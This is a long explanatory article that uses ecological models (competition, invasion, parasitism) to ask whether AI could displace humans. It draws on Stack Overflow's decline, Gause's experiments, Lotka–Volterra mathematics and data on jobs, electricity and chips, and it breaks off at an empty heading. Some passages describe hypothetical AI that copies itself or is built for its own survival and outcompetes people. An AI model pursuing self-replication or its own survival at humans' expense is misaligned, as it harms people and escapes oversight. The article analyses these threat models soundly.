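# Parasitism, invasive species and competitive exclusion as models of AI displacing humans

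## What the ecological comparisons claim

Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) use models from ecology to describe what might happen to humans who share the world with capable machines. Three of these models recur. In competitive exclusion, two species need the same scarce resource, and one eliminates the other. In biological invasion, people carry a species to a new region, where it spreads and causes harm. In parasitism, an organism lives on or in another, its host, and gains at the host's expense. Writers apply these models to individual people, to the human species, and to institutions such as courts, universities and markets.

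### The case of Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer each other's questions for free. It opened to the public in 2008 and now holds roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026). The archive's licences allow reuse, and AI developers used it heavily. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, note that data from the site's parent network were a core part of the training material for the last openly documented language models (programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of it). OpenAI also signed a partnership with the site in 2024.

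In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on such a model. Programmers posted about 109,000 questions on Stack Overflow that month. In September 2026 they posted fewer than 1,000, according to KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026).

The site's decline began before ChatGPT appeared. Monthly questions peaked at about 207,000 in March 2014 and had nearly halved by the time the chatbot was released. Many users blame moderators who closed questions quickly and a harsh tone towards beginners. Researchers have tried to separate ChatGPT's effect from this older trend. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) estimates that ChatGPT reduced weekly posts by 16%. According to *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (2025), the version of that paper published in 2024 put the loss at 25% within six months, relative to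 similar sites in Russia and China, where people had no official access to ChatGPT. New posts received about as many votes as older ones had, so ChatGPT was replacing more than just low-quality questions.

The mix of remaining questions supports the same conclusion. Han and colleagues sorted 54,600 questions by difficulty. The share of basic questions fell from about a third before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years after its release, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%. The fall in easy questions came almost entirely in topics the site already covered extensively, where a model trained on that material would answer best.

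The case resembles parasitism in that the models gained from the site's archive, and the site then lost the people who were adding to it. Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found high-reputation users withdrawing at an accelerating pace, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). The case also resembles competition, since the chatbot and the site both need programmers to bring them questions, and programmers seldom take the same question to both.

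The company that runs the site describes something closer to partnership. In October 2026, its head of community responded to predictions of the site's death in a statement carried by Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026). In the company's survey, 64% of respondents visited less often for simple questions, but developers also reported asking harder ones and coming to check what an AI had told them. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) adds that generative AI may make it easier for people who used to only read the site to write answers too, though users do not benefit equally. The programmer who gets an answer in seconds is also better off, at least that day. Whether the relationship counts as a partnership depends on which two parties one compares, and over what period.

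### How ecologists classify relations between species

Ecologists classify the relation between two species by the effect each has on the other. The effect of species B on species A is positive if A's growth rate per head rises as B becomes more abundant, negative if it falls, and zero if it doesn't change. In symbols, this is the sign of ∂g/∂N, where g is A's growth rate per head and N is the number of B. The effect of A on B is defined the same way.

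| Relation | Effect on A | Effect on B | Example (A, then B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | − | − | Two trees that shade each other |
| Parasitism | + | − | A tapeworm and the person it lives in |
| Predation | + | − | A fox and a rabbit |
| Mutualism | + | + | A bee and the clover it pollinates |
| Commensalism | + | 0 | An orchid and the tree it grows on |
| Amensalism | − | 0 | Insects in the grass and the cattle that trample them |

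Parasitism and predation have the same signs, but a parasite lives on or in its host and usually doesn't kill it at once. The signs can change with circumstances. Oxpeckers, African birds that ride on large mammals, eat ticks but also peck at open wounds and drink the blood. An animal may therefore gain from the birds if it has many ticks but lose if it has few.

Invasion is a process, so it does not appear in the table. People bring a species to a region, where it breeds and spreads. It may compete with one native species, eat another and live as a parasite on a third. Calling AI an invader therefore does not specify what it would do to humans.

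A species' niche is the set of conditions and resources it needs, together with its effect on them. The niche of a trout includes cold water, oxygen and insects, and also the fall in insect numbers that trout cause. Usually one resource, called the limiting resource, runs short before the others and limits the population's growth. Carrying capacity is the population size that an environment can sustain for one species living alone. If a lake's insects can feed 500 trout year after year, the lake's carrying capacity for trout is 500. If the lake has 600 trout, deaths will outnumber births until the population falls back to 500. If someone adds a second insect-eating fish, fewer trout will live there, but the carrying capacity for trout stays at 500 because it is defined for trout living alone.

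In biology, an organism's fitness is the number of surviving offspring it can be expected to leave. A sickly animal with many young has higher fitness than a healthy one with none. Natural selection occurs when individuals differ in heritable traits that affect how many offspring they leave. The traits of those that leave more become more common, without anyone intending it. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, apply the idea to lineages of AI, which are groups of systems that share inherited features, such as successive versions of one model family. A lineage reproduces when people deploy more copies of it, varies through training, and competes with other lineages for computing power, capital and attention.

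### What each model implies for humans

If competitive exclusion is the right model, humans lose a contest for resources, even if nobody wishes them harm. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes one version of this as part of a broader argument that humans could lose influence over society step by step as AI replaces them in social institutions. In this scenario, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and necessities become unaffordable even while the economy as a whole grows.

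*Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, a 2023 opinion piece in Scientific American, makes a similar argument through a thought experiment. Two countries run by AI no longer need human workers. One devotes itself to its people's pleasures, while the other spends less on its people and more on resources and technology, grows stronger, and perhaps takes over the first. (The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks examined that year how competition among developers could favour AI like the second country's.) The thought experiment assumes that caring for humans uses resources and brings a country nothing in return, and that the two countries compete hard enough for this to matter. The piece also gives a reason to doubt that AI would displace humans. Bacteria did not disappear when animals and plants evolved. Many went on living much as before, and others moved into animals' guts.

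In the invasion model, AI overruns humans as rats have overrun islands whose birds nest on the ground. The model emphasises speed and the lack of defences, since native species have had a long time to adapt to one another but no time to adapt to the newcomer. Humans correspond to the native species, and their laws and customs are the defences that may come too late.

On the parasitism model, AI benefits from humans and weakens them without killing them. *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?* (Hu-Bolz and Stovold, 2025) describes how this could happen to one person. The person can find something out by examining the world or by asking a machine, which takes less effort but is less reliable. Each exchange gives the machine more information about the person and their surroundings. Meanwhile the person gets less practice at examining the world, so doing it becomes harder and they turn to the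 machine again. Eventually they can't work well without it. Hu-Bolz and Stovold studied this loop with simulated agents and did not measure loss of ability in real users, so the parasitic outcome is a possibility they have not yet observed.

The models differ on whether AI needs people. A competitor does better without its rival, whereas a parasite dies if it runs out of hosts. The choice between the models therefore depends a good deal on whether AI developers can do without fresh human work.

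### Butler's letter and the first essays on artificial life

The comparison dates back almost to Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859). In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler sent a letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, under the name Cellarius. He traced all machinery back to the lever, as if to a common ancestor, and proposed that usefulness to people shaped machines as natural selection shaped animals and plants. He suggested that watches might one day drive clocks to extinction. He concluded that people were building their own successors, and that man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man".

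Butler expected humans to fare rather well. He wrote that machines would treat people kindly, as people on the whole treat their horses, dogs, cattle and sheep, because machines would depend on people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. But farmers depend on their sheep and still slaughter them. Dependence gives a farmer a reason to keep the flock in existence, but it does not ensure that any one sheep fares well. Butler saw this difficulty and replied that machines, at least, could not eat people.

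He added that the dependence would last only until machines developed reproductive organs of their own. He thought that day was remote, but he noted that machines already helped to make machines and that people had every interest in taking this further. After promising his readers a comfortable domestication, he called for the destruction of every machine. He said that any objection that this was impossible would prove that the servitude had already begun. It is hard to tell how much of this he meant.

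The physicist Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin (1991) made a similar argument in earnest in *Artificial Life*. They predicted that within 50 to 100 years, organisms designed by humans would reproduce and evolve beyond their initial form. Their closest example of such an organism was the computer virus, which copies itself, stores a description of itself, and uses a computer much as a biological virus uses a cell. But random changes to its program nearly always destroy it, and it evolves mainly when programmers rewrite it.

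Farmer and Belin expected the relation between machines and humans to pass through stages. At first people change the designs of machines for commercial purposes, as they do with cars, so that one species engineers the genome of another "for the mutual advantage of both". Later the machines gain the ability to change their own designs. This evolution would be far faster than biological evolution, because a designer can write an improvement straight into the next generation without waiting for it to arise by chance. Farmer and Belin call it Lamarckian, after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who believed that animals pass on characteristics they acquire during life. Once the machines equal humans in complexity and in capacity to process information, they may compete with humans, which would move the relation from plus/plus to minus/minus in the table.

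Their advice differed from Butler's. They wanted people to shape artificial life early, while people still controlled its form and drives, and they warned that self-reproducing weapons might be impossible to dismantle later. But for both them and Butler, a good relation between people and machines depends on the machines still needing people to reproduce.

### Three uses of an analogy

A comparison between AI and a species can serve three purposes, and writers easily shift from one to another. The most modest is illustration. For example, calling ChatGPT a parasite on Stack Overflow quickly conveys the claim that ChatGPT benefited from the site without benefiting it in return, but provides no evidence for that claim.

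An analogy can also suggest hypotheses. If the chatbot and the site compete for questions, the site should lose most where the chatbot answers best and keep more of the rest. Han and colleagues found roughly this pattern, although they had reasoned from how language models learn, not from ecology. The comparison with a parasite suggests that if the models live off the site, they should do worse on new programming tools as the supply of fresh questions shrinks. KIberblick treats it as an open question whether documentation and code can make up for the missing material. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026), a study of Korean Wikipedia, repeats the broader concern that generative AI may erode the bodies of text on which it depends. Testing either hypothesis requires evidence from programmers and models rather than from biology.

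The most demanding use of an ecological comparison is as a predictive model. The writer then has to say what each term of the model stands for in the world and how to measure it. Models of parasites, for example, include the death rate of the hosts. In the case of Stack Overflow, the host could be the website, the company or the volunteers. If it is the volunteers, their death rate might be the share who stop posting each month, but unlike dead animals, volunteers who stop can come back. If it is the company, the host is still operating and launching products. Each choice yields a different forecast, and some terms of the ecological models may have no counterpart in the human case.

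Lo and Zhao state what the ecological terms in their model correspond to in AI. The individual is one running instance of an AI system. An aligned instance spends some of its resources on a service to humans, while a self-directed instance spends everything on copying itself. Instances of one lineage share the same infrastructure, so a single failure can hit all of them at once, and humans can then choose to restore the ones that served them. A reader may doubt that real systems divide so neatly, or suspect that a company would restore whichever system its customers pay for. Because the assumptions are explicit, the reader can work out which conclusions would change. A writer who wants to predict competitive exclusion likewise has to name at least the two populations and the resource that limits them both.

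## Competitive exclusion: when one competitor eliminates another

The principle of competitive exclusion is that two species limited by the same resource in the same way cannot coexist indefinitely. It began with equations that Alfred Lotka in the United States and Vito Volterra in Italy wrote in the 1920s and early 1930s for populations that compete for food. Lotka and Volterra found that a species with any advantage would eventually displace the other completely. The Soviet biologist Georgy Gause then tested this with living organisms and published the results in *The Struggle for Existence* (1934).

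### Gause's experiments

Gause worked with *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond organism that eats bacteria. He put twenty *Paramecium caudatum*, twenty *P. aurelia*, or twenty of each into tubes holding 5 cubic centimetres of salt solution at 26°C. The bacteria he fed them could not multiply in that solution, so he controlled the food supply. Every day he spun the tubes in a centrifuge until the cells sank, drew off the old liquid and poured in a fresh dose of bacteria. Every other day he rinsed the cells to remove their waste. He also removed a tenth of each culture every day, counted the cells in it and destroyed them.

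Because Gause added food every day, he could see what happened once the two species together were eating everything he gave them. With a single dose, both would have multiplied until the food ran out, and he would have learned only how they divided it.

When grown alone, each species multiplied and then levelled off in an S-shaped curve. When the two were grown together, both increased for about eight days, by which time they were using all the food. *P. caudatum* then declined while *P. aurelia* kept increasing. Gause repeated the experiment several times, and one species always displaced the other entirely. A third organism, *Stylonychia pustulata*, was outcompeted by both *Paramecium* species.

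He then simplified the conditions further by using fewer bacteria and a less acidic solution. Because a *P. aurelia* cell is about 0.4 times the size of a *P. caudatum* cell, he compared the volumes of the populations instead of the numbers of cells. Alone, *P. aurelia* levelled off at 105 units of volume and *P. caudatum* at 64. When he doubled the bacteria, the populations roughly doubled, to 195 and 137, which confirmed that food was the limiting resource. When the two species were grown together, *P. aurelia* again outcompeted *P. caudatum*.

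In another pairing, *P. caudatum* survived alongside *P. bursaria* in tubes that contained both bacteria and yeast, according to Macmillan's textbook chapter *Resource partitioning allows species to coexist despite overlapping use of limiting resources*. Gause's explanation was that *P. caudatum* and *P. aurelia* both lived on the bacteria, while *P. bursaria* ate the yeast. Biologists left these feeding habits largely unexamined. When Pritchard, Porter and Montagnes (2016), in *Did Gause Have a Yeast Infection?*, wanted to model *Paramecium* feeding on yeast, they found no experimental work on it since Gause's own.

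*P. aurelia*'s advantage depended on the conditions. The bacterium in Gause's tubes gave off waste that slowed *P. caudatum*'s growth. Gause, Nastukova and Alpatov (1934), in *The influence of biologically conditioned media*, found that under other conditions *P. caudatum* multiplied faster, while *P. aurelia* was more resistant to waste. Gause concluded that *P. caudatum* would have the advantage where success depended on eating quickly, and *P. aurelia* where it depended on tolerating waste.

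### The Lotka–Volterra equations

The equations for two competing species are:

dN1/dt = r1 × N1 × (K1 − N1 − a12 × N2) / K1

dN2/dt = r2 × N2 × (K2 − N2 − a21 × N1) / K2

N1 and N2 are the population sizes of species 1 and species 2, and dN1/dt is the rate at which N1 changes. r1 is the growth rate per head of species 1 when it is rare and has no competitors, and K1 is its carrying capacity. The competition coefficient a12 is the effect of one individual of species 2 on species 1, relative to the effect of one more individual of species 1. If a12 is 0.4, ten individuals of species 2 hold species 1 back as much as four more individuals of species 1 would. The symbols r2, K2 and a21 have the same meanings for species 2.

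Gause showed in a separate experiment that a coefficient can correspond to a physical measurement. He grew two yeasts in sugar solution, where the alcohol they produce eventually stops their growth. With some air, one yeast produced 1.25 times as much alcohol as the other for the same volume of cells, and the coefficient he calculated from the growth curves was also 1.25. With almost no air, the alcohol ratio was about 2.1 but the coefficient from the growth curves was about 3.1, and he suspected that other waste products were involved.

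The equations show when a species can survive. Suppose species 2 has the habitat to itself, so that N2 equals K2, and a few individuals of species 1 arrive. N1 is close to zero, so the expression in brackets in the first equation becomes K1 − a12 × K2. Species 1 increases if this is positive, which means that K1 must exceed a12 × K2. By the same reasoning, species 2 can recover from low numbers if K2 exceeds a21 × K1. There are four possible outcomes:

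| | K2 exceeds a21 × K1 | K2 is less than a21 × K1 |
|---|---|---|
| **K1 exceeds a12 × K2** | Both species persist | Species 1 eliminates species 2 |
| **K1 is less than a12 × K2** | Species 2 eliminates species 1 | The species with a large enough head start eliminates the other |

Take K1 = 100, K2 = 200, a12 = 0.4 and a21 = 0.5. Species 1 passes its test, since 100 exceeds 0.4 × 200 = 80, and species 2 passes easily, since 200 exceeds 0.5 × 100 = 50. The populations settle where both bracketed expressions are zero:

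N1 = (K1 − a12 × K2) / (1 − a12 × a21) = 20 / 0.8 = 25

N2 = (K2 − a21 × K1) / (1 − a12 × a21) = 150 / 0.8 = 187.5

If K2 rises to 225, perhaps because species 2 has become better at digesting its food, the stable number of species 1 falls to 12.5. At K2 = 250, a12 × K2 equals K1 and species 1 declines to zero. It declines only because species 2 has become more numerous. Species 1 itself has not changed, and each individual of species 2 harms it no more than before.

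The growth rates r1 and r2 do not appear in these conditions, yet Gause attributed *P. aurelia*'s victory mainly to its faster growth. The reason lies in his coefficients, which he estimated from how much each species ate. They were 1.64 for the effect of *P. caudatum* on *P. aurelia* and 0.61 for the reverse. Since 1.64 × 64 is 105 and 0.61 × 105 is 64, the two species were exactly tied, and any mixture that used up the food could have lasted. The tie was inevitable because he had calculated 1.64 by dividing 105 by 64.

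Gause's daily sampling decided the outcome in favor of *P. aurelia*. Each time he removed a tenth of both populations, *P. aurelia* recovered faster. If the equations include that loss, the carrying capacities drop to about 95 for *P. aurelia* and 55.5 for *P. caudatum*. *P. aurelia* then passes its test, with 95 against 91, and *P. caudatum* fails, with 55.5 against 58. Gause thought that fluctuations in wild populations eliminate weaker competitors in much the same way. But a different rate of loss, or one that fell more heavily on one species, could have changed the result.

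Even in these tubes the coefficients did not stay constant. For the first few days *P. caudatum* grew better with its competitor than alone, apparently because the bacteria were too dense for it, and Gause had to change the coefficient partway through his calculation. In *gauseR*, Mühlbauer, Schulze and colleagues (2020) used modern software to refit the equations to his counts, and closely matched both species with constant coefficients. However, they chose the coefficients to fit those same counts, so the match does not show that anyone could have forecast the outcome.

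### Tilman's rule

The Lotka–Volterra equations do not include the resource that species compete for. The ecologist David Tilman developed a theory that does, and its best-known result is that the species able to persist at the lowest level of that resource outcompetes the others.

*Competition*, a university course text, derives the result from a simple model. Each species has a birth rate per head of b × R, where R is the amount of resource, and a constant death rate per head of d. Its numbers hold steady when R = d/b, a level ecologists call R*. A species living alone multiplies until it has drawn the resource down to its own R*. A competitor with a higher R* then has fewer births than deaths and declines. A competitor with a lower R* can still grow, and it draws the resource down below what the first species needs.

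Suppose two algae share the phosphate in a pond. Alga A has b = 0.5 and d = 0.1, so its R* is 0.2. Alga B has b = 0.8 and d = 0.2, so its R* is 0.25. When phosphate is at 1, B grows faster, at 0.6 per day compared with 0.4 for A. But once the algae have reduced phosphate to 0.22, A still grows slightly while B shrinks, and eventually only A remains.

The winner therefore need not grow faster than its rival, attack it or even come near it. The result does depend on death rates. If B's death rate fell from 0.2 to 0.15, its R* would drop to about 0.19 and B would win. The rule also lets ecologists predict the winner before the two species meet, because they can measure R* for each one separately. To estimate a12 and a21, they usually have to observe the species together.

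The rule was extended to a general claim that species cannot coexist if they outnumber the resources they live on. Armstrong and McGehee (1976), in *Coexistence of Species Competing for Shared Resources*, found that all the earlier proofs assumed that growth rises linearly with the supply of each resource. They dropped that assumption and built a model in which any number of species coexist on four resources. In *Competitive Exclusion* (1980), they listed more assumptions and cases where breaking one allows coexistence. For example, two predators can live on one prey species if they eat it at different stages of its life, and two species can share a single resource if the environment varies over time.

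### Hardin's principle and the problem of testing it

The American biologist Garrett Hardin gave the principle its usual name in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle* (1960) and stated it in its shortest form as "Complete competitors cannot coexist." He said he chose these words partly because all four are ambiguous, so that nobody would think the matter settled. It means that if two populations that don't interbreed live in the same place and do exactly the same thing there, and one multiplies even slightly faster, the other will die out. Hardin added that no two species are exactly equal, so one always has an advantage.

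Hardin illustrated this with a hypothetical savings bank that pays one depositor 2% compound interest and another 2.01%. Whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, the bank confiscates one million, taking from each in proportion to what they hold. Eventually the second depositor has all the money. Hardin's point was that no difference is too small to matter. But the principle doesn't specify how long exclusion takes. If the two depositors start with equal savings and the bank pays interest once a year, the favoured one needs about 47,000 years to own 99% of the money.

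Hardin also argued that facts alone could neither prove nor disprove the principle. If a biologist puts two apparently identical species together and one dies out, the biologist counts this as confirmation. If both survive, the biologist assumes they differ in some way and looks for the difference. Hardin accepted that this was circular but thought the principle no worse off than Newton's first law, under which a body moves in a straight line unless a force acts on it. Nobody has seen a body free of all forces, because gravity acts on everything. Scientists test the law together with the rest of mechanics, and he thought they should test exclusion together with the rest of ecology.

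In a reply titled *Competitive Exclusion* (1960), the ecologist L. C. Cole called the principle a "trite maxim" that might lead people to neglect important evidence. The danger is real when a biologist looks for differences only after two species have coexisted, because any two species differ in some way. The danger is much smaller when the biologist first measures what each species needs and then predicts the result, as Tilman's rule allows.

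Hardin could point to the British ornithologist David Lack as someone the principle had led to a better question. Lack had studied the Galápagos ground finches and at first thought their different beak sizes served mainly as recognition marks. After reading Gause, he asked what kept three similar finch species on one island from eliminating each other, and came to think the likely answer was their differences in beak and diet.

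Thomas Park and his collaborators spent more than a decade putting two species of flour beetle together in closed containers. One species always died out, but under some conditions which one varied, however carefully they repeated the set-up. The equations allow for something similar when a head start decides the outcome, since small accidents early on could give either species that head start. Hardin thought it far from clear how to interpret these results. But Park's work shows that biologists may be able to predict that one competitor will die out without being able to predict which.

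Hardin also extended the principle to commerce. He argued that unrestrained competition between sellers of the same product ends in monopoly, and that businesses know this, so they form cartels, lobby for protective laws or sell something slightly different. Governments pass antimonopoly laws for the same reason. Unlike paramecia, merchants can foresee exclusion and change the rules. Ugo Bardi's *The Limits to AIs* applies the principle to humans and AI, which compete for land to use for crops or solar panels.

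### Plankton and other evidence from the field

Phytoplankton are microscopic organisms that drift in open water and live on sunlight and dissolved nutrients. Dozens of species can share one well-mixed lake, though all need much the same nutrients, such as nitrogen and phosphorus. In summer these nutrients run so short that competition should be severe and one species should eliminate the rest. *The Paradox of the Plankton* (1961), by the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson, discusses why this does not happen.

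Hutchinson's main explanation compares how long one species would take to eliminate another under constant conditions with how long conditions stay constant. In a controlled laboratory vessel, they stay constant long enough for one species to eliminate the other. Among organisms whose generations last days or weeks, such as plankton and many insects, the season changes before any species has eliminated its competitors, and the advantage can pass to another species. Birds and mammals live for years, so exclusion takes many seasons, and a species has to cope with the whole range of conditions to win. Hutchinson noticed that the principle's main supporters had worked either in laboratories or with birds and mammals in the field, while its leading critics had mostly studied insects.

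He saw a problem with his own explanation. If the species were merely taking turns, bad luck should occasionally wipe some of them out. Yet sediments from Linsley Pond in Connecticut showed that the same few kinds of diatom, an alga with a glassy shell, had lived there together for very long periods. He therefore considered other causes too. Some algae need vitamins that their competitors release. A predator may hold back the stronger competitor. Some lake species may be bottom-dwellers from near the shore that drift into open water for only part of the year.

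Hutchinson called the theory "analytically true and in a certain sense tautological", and for that reason he trusted it as a guide. The conclusion follows from the assumptions, so if exclusion does not occur among the plankton in a lake, at least one assumption is false there. But the equations cannot predict exclusion in a particular lake until someone has checked the assumptions there.

Complete exclusion is rarely observed elsewhere in nature, according to LibreTexts' *Ecological Consequences of Competition*. In *Limitations of the Competitive Exclusion Principle*, Savile (1960) described closely related arctic plants that often grow together despite having extremely similar needs. He thought the severe physical environment there often overrides competition. Gause knew of one clear case of exclusion, in which one crayfish species had completely replaced another, but also of related terns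 that lived side by side in slightly different niches.

Apparent cases of exclusion can also mislead. In a passage that Hardin reprints, Charles Darwin wrote that imported honeybees were rapidly exterminating Australia's small stingless bee, but stingless bees still live in Australia. Still, the shortage of observed cases is only weak evidence against the principle, because an exclusion that ended long ago leaves only species that differ, which ecologists now find living together.

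### Niche differences and competitive ability

The ecologist Peter Chesson brought many of these explanations into one framework in *Mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity* (2000). He measures stable coexistence by how well each species recovers after becoming rare. When two species compete, members of the rare one mostly meet members of the other. If these compete with them less than their own kind would, the rare species faces less competition and can recover. Broekman et al. (2019) state the general requirement that competition within each species be sufficiently stronger than competition between them.

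The more unequal two species are as competitors, the less their niches can overlap if both are to survive. In the Lotka–Volterra equations, niche overlap is √(a12 × a21), which is 0 if the species don't affect each other and 1 if, on average, they limit each other as much as they limit their own kind. The competitive ability of species 2 relative to species 1 is (K2/K1) × √(a12/a21). When species 2 is the stronger competitor, both survive if this ratio is less than 1 divided by the overlap.

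A much weaker competitor can persist if its niche is different enough from its rival's. In the worked example, the overlap is √0.2, or 0.45, so species 1 persists only if species 2 is less than 2.24 times as strong. With K2 at 200, species 2 is 1.79 times as strong and both persist. With K2 at 250, the ratio reaches 2.24 and species 1 is lost. If the species then come to differ more in what they eat, so that a12 and a21 both fall by half, the ratio stays at 2.24 but the limit rises to 4.47, and species 1 recovers to about 53.

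Chesson therefore separates two kinds of mechanism. Stabilising mechanisms, such as different diets or predators that concentrate on whichever prey is common, help a species when it is rare. Equalising mechanisms only narrow the gap in competitive ability. Hardin's two depositors are almost perfectly equal but have no stabilising mechanism, so one still very slowly loses everything. The changing weather Hutchinson had in mind can be stabilising, but only if the species respond to it differently, so that a rare species has good spells when its competitors are doing badly.

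The two kinds are hard to separate in practice. The coefficient a12 appears in both formulas, so if species 1 starts to use a food that species 2 ignores, the niches move apart and the gap in competitive ability narrows at the same time. An ecologist who wants to know whether a species will last may find it simpler to reduce its numbers and see whether it recovers.

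## Whether humans and AI compete for the same resources

In the competition equations, a species survives if its carrying capacity exceeds its rival's carrying capacity multiplied by the harm each member of the rival species does to it. Human survival therefore depends on how much AI the world can run and how much each unit of AI takes from people. Both quantities vary by resource. A data centre, a building full of computers that run AI and other software, draws on the same electricity supply as a hospital but does not consume food.

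An economy also differs from a test tube in that people mostly get resources such as land or electricity by paying for them, whereas *Paramecium* takes whatever bacteria it can swallow. Companies bid for the resources AI uses, with money from their customers and investors. In *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics*, Yang and Zhai (2025) expect most AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) to keep acting for human owners, so a contest between an agent and a person will usually be a contest between two people. Only agents designed for their own survival would compete with humans as a separate species. Yang and Zhai doubt that such agents will become common, because they would be dangerous and of little economic use.

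People who lose a job to AI may still have an income from savings, a pension or welfare, and even those who lose most of their income may still be able to afford food and a home. Only the loss of food, shelter and energy resembles what happened to Gause's *P. caudatum*, and evidence of job losses does not by itself show that people are losing these necessities.

### Paid work

In the labour market, the scarce resource is the money customers will pay to get tasks done. Workers and companies that sell AI both want it, and they overlap in the share of tasks that AI can do well enough to sell.

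The Remote Labor Index measures part of this overlap. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced the test and reported that the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. By this measure, the overlap grew about sixteenfold in 13 months. The index covers only work that a freelancer can do on a computer and deliver online, so it leaves out jobs such as plumbing and nursing.

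Employment figures have moved much less. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The bank also estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its trend. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although hiring had stalled and payrolls fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). The layoff count could be too high, because executives may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or too low, because it misses firms that stop hiring beginners without laying anyone off. None of these figures shows what people earned after they lost their jobs.

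When AI agents and people bid for the same task, the agent can usually bid lower, because a person has to cover living expenses. In *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026) simulated a freelance market in which language models bid against each other. The model that won the largest share of the work bid an average of 55% of the advertised budget. When the previous round's winning prices were visible, the models undercut each other and prices kept falling.

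Agents can also take several jobs at once. In simulations with simple workers, a few took most of the work when every job needed the same skill, but the work was spread much more evenly when there were 64 kinds of job. That fits the ecological rule that a weaker competitor needs a different niche. Chiu and colleagues cite evidence that human freelancers began applying for a wider range of jobs after generative AI arrived. But no humans took part in the simulation, so it cannot show how many people would find a niche.

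### Electricity and land

People and data centres use the same electricity, but so far data centres use little of it. They consumed 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That was 1.7% of the 28,600 TWh consumed worldwide, a total given in the agency's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*. The data centres' share includes computing for email, shopping and films as well as AI.

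In November 2026 the agency projected that data centres would use about 1,000 TWh by 2030 (Kitson 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). Its projection from earlier that year, 950 TWh, was about 3% of world demand. The agency expects total electricity consumption to grow by 2,100 TWh between 2025 and 2027, more than four times what all data centres use now. Electricity supply can grow, unlike the fixed daily dose of bacteria that Gause fed his *Paramecium*, because power companies build more capacity when customers will pay for it.

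Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that the data centres planned in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support. A town can therefore run short of power long before the world does. The article also lists slow grid connections and shortages of memory, power equipment and the packaging that joins chips together as constraints on data centres. People need very little of most of these things, which matters for the argument about comparative advantage below.

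Data centres' share is small today but may become large. The agency's figures for 2025 and 2030 imply that their use will grow by about 14% a year. If that rate continued and all other uses grew by 3.5% a year, data centres would use as much as everything else combined in about 40 years. Few trends last that long, and this one could slow or speed up well before then.

AI needs land mainly for its power supply. Bardi worries that solar panels could crowd out farming until humans are "paneled out", but data centres would need a modest area in 2030, roughly 2,850 square kilometres, or a little more than Luxembourg. This assumes that they use 1,000 TWh a year, an average of 114 gigawatts, and that all of it comes from solar panels at the best sites on Earth. Bardi puts the average sunlight at those sites at 200 watts per square metre, and a typical panel turns about a fifth of that into electricity.

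Bardi expects the competition to be temporary. He thinks AI will move most of its energy supply into space, because a solar panel in orbit receives 1,360 watts per square metre day and night, about seven times as much as at those best sites. On Earth, AI would stay in sunny deserts, where few people live. Between 30% and 40% of the ice-free land is poor for solar power but good enough for people to live on. Bardi compares the edge of this land to a treeline, above which grass grows because trees can't.

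One weakness of the comparison is that trees cannot live above the treeline, whereas solar panels still work in places like Germany, though less well. Bardi concedes that AI could still cover such places. His boundary therefore holds only if power from orbit costs less than power from less sunny land, and he acknowledges that engineers still have to deal with waste heat and radiation damage in space. AI would also go on mining the Earth. In his forecast, humans survive in smaller numbers, with few minerals left and perhaps only an agricultural economy.

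### Memory chips and attention

AI servers already compete with phones and laptops for memory chips. The market research firm IDC estimates that AI orders and long-term supply agreements take about half of the available capacity, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Your Next Phone Could Cost 30% More*. Phone and computer makers bid against AI buyers for these chips and pass the cost on to their customers.

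In *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*, Popal, Jeronimo and Reith (2026) forecast for IDC that the average phone would cost $581 in 2026, up 27.6%, which implies about $455 in 2025. IDC now expects the average to reach $682 in 2027, about 50% more than in 2025, according to Gangwar (2026) in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*. The firm expects phone makers to ship 14% fewer phones in 2026 and another 12.6% fewer in 2027.

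The average price is rising partly because cheap phones are disappearing. IDC expects about 180 million phones under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. In the competition equations, the poorest buyers correspond to the population that fails its survival condition in this market. They lose a phone, which many people also use to bank and find work, but they don't lose their food. Factories can also eventually make more memory, though Faisal reports that IDC expects no relief until late 2028.

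Each person has only about sixteen waking hours of attention a day, and AI companies compete for it with newspapers, friends and employers. Software doesn't need attention to run in the way it needs electricity, but a company with no users would soon stop paying for chips. AI competes for attention most directly with people who answer questions or write for an audience. Stack Overflow's volunteers, for example, lost most of their questions to chatbots, though the programmers who asked the questions had as much time as before.

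### Comparative advantage

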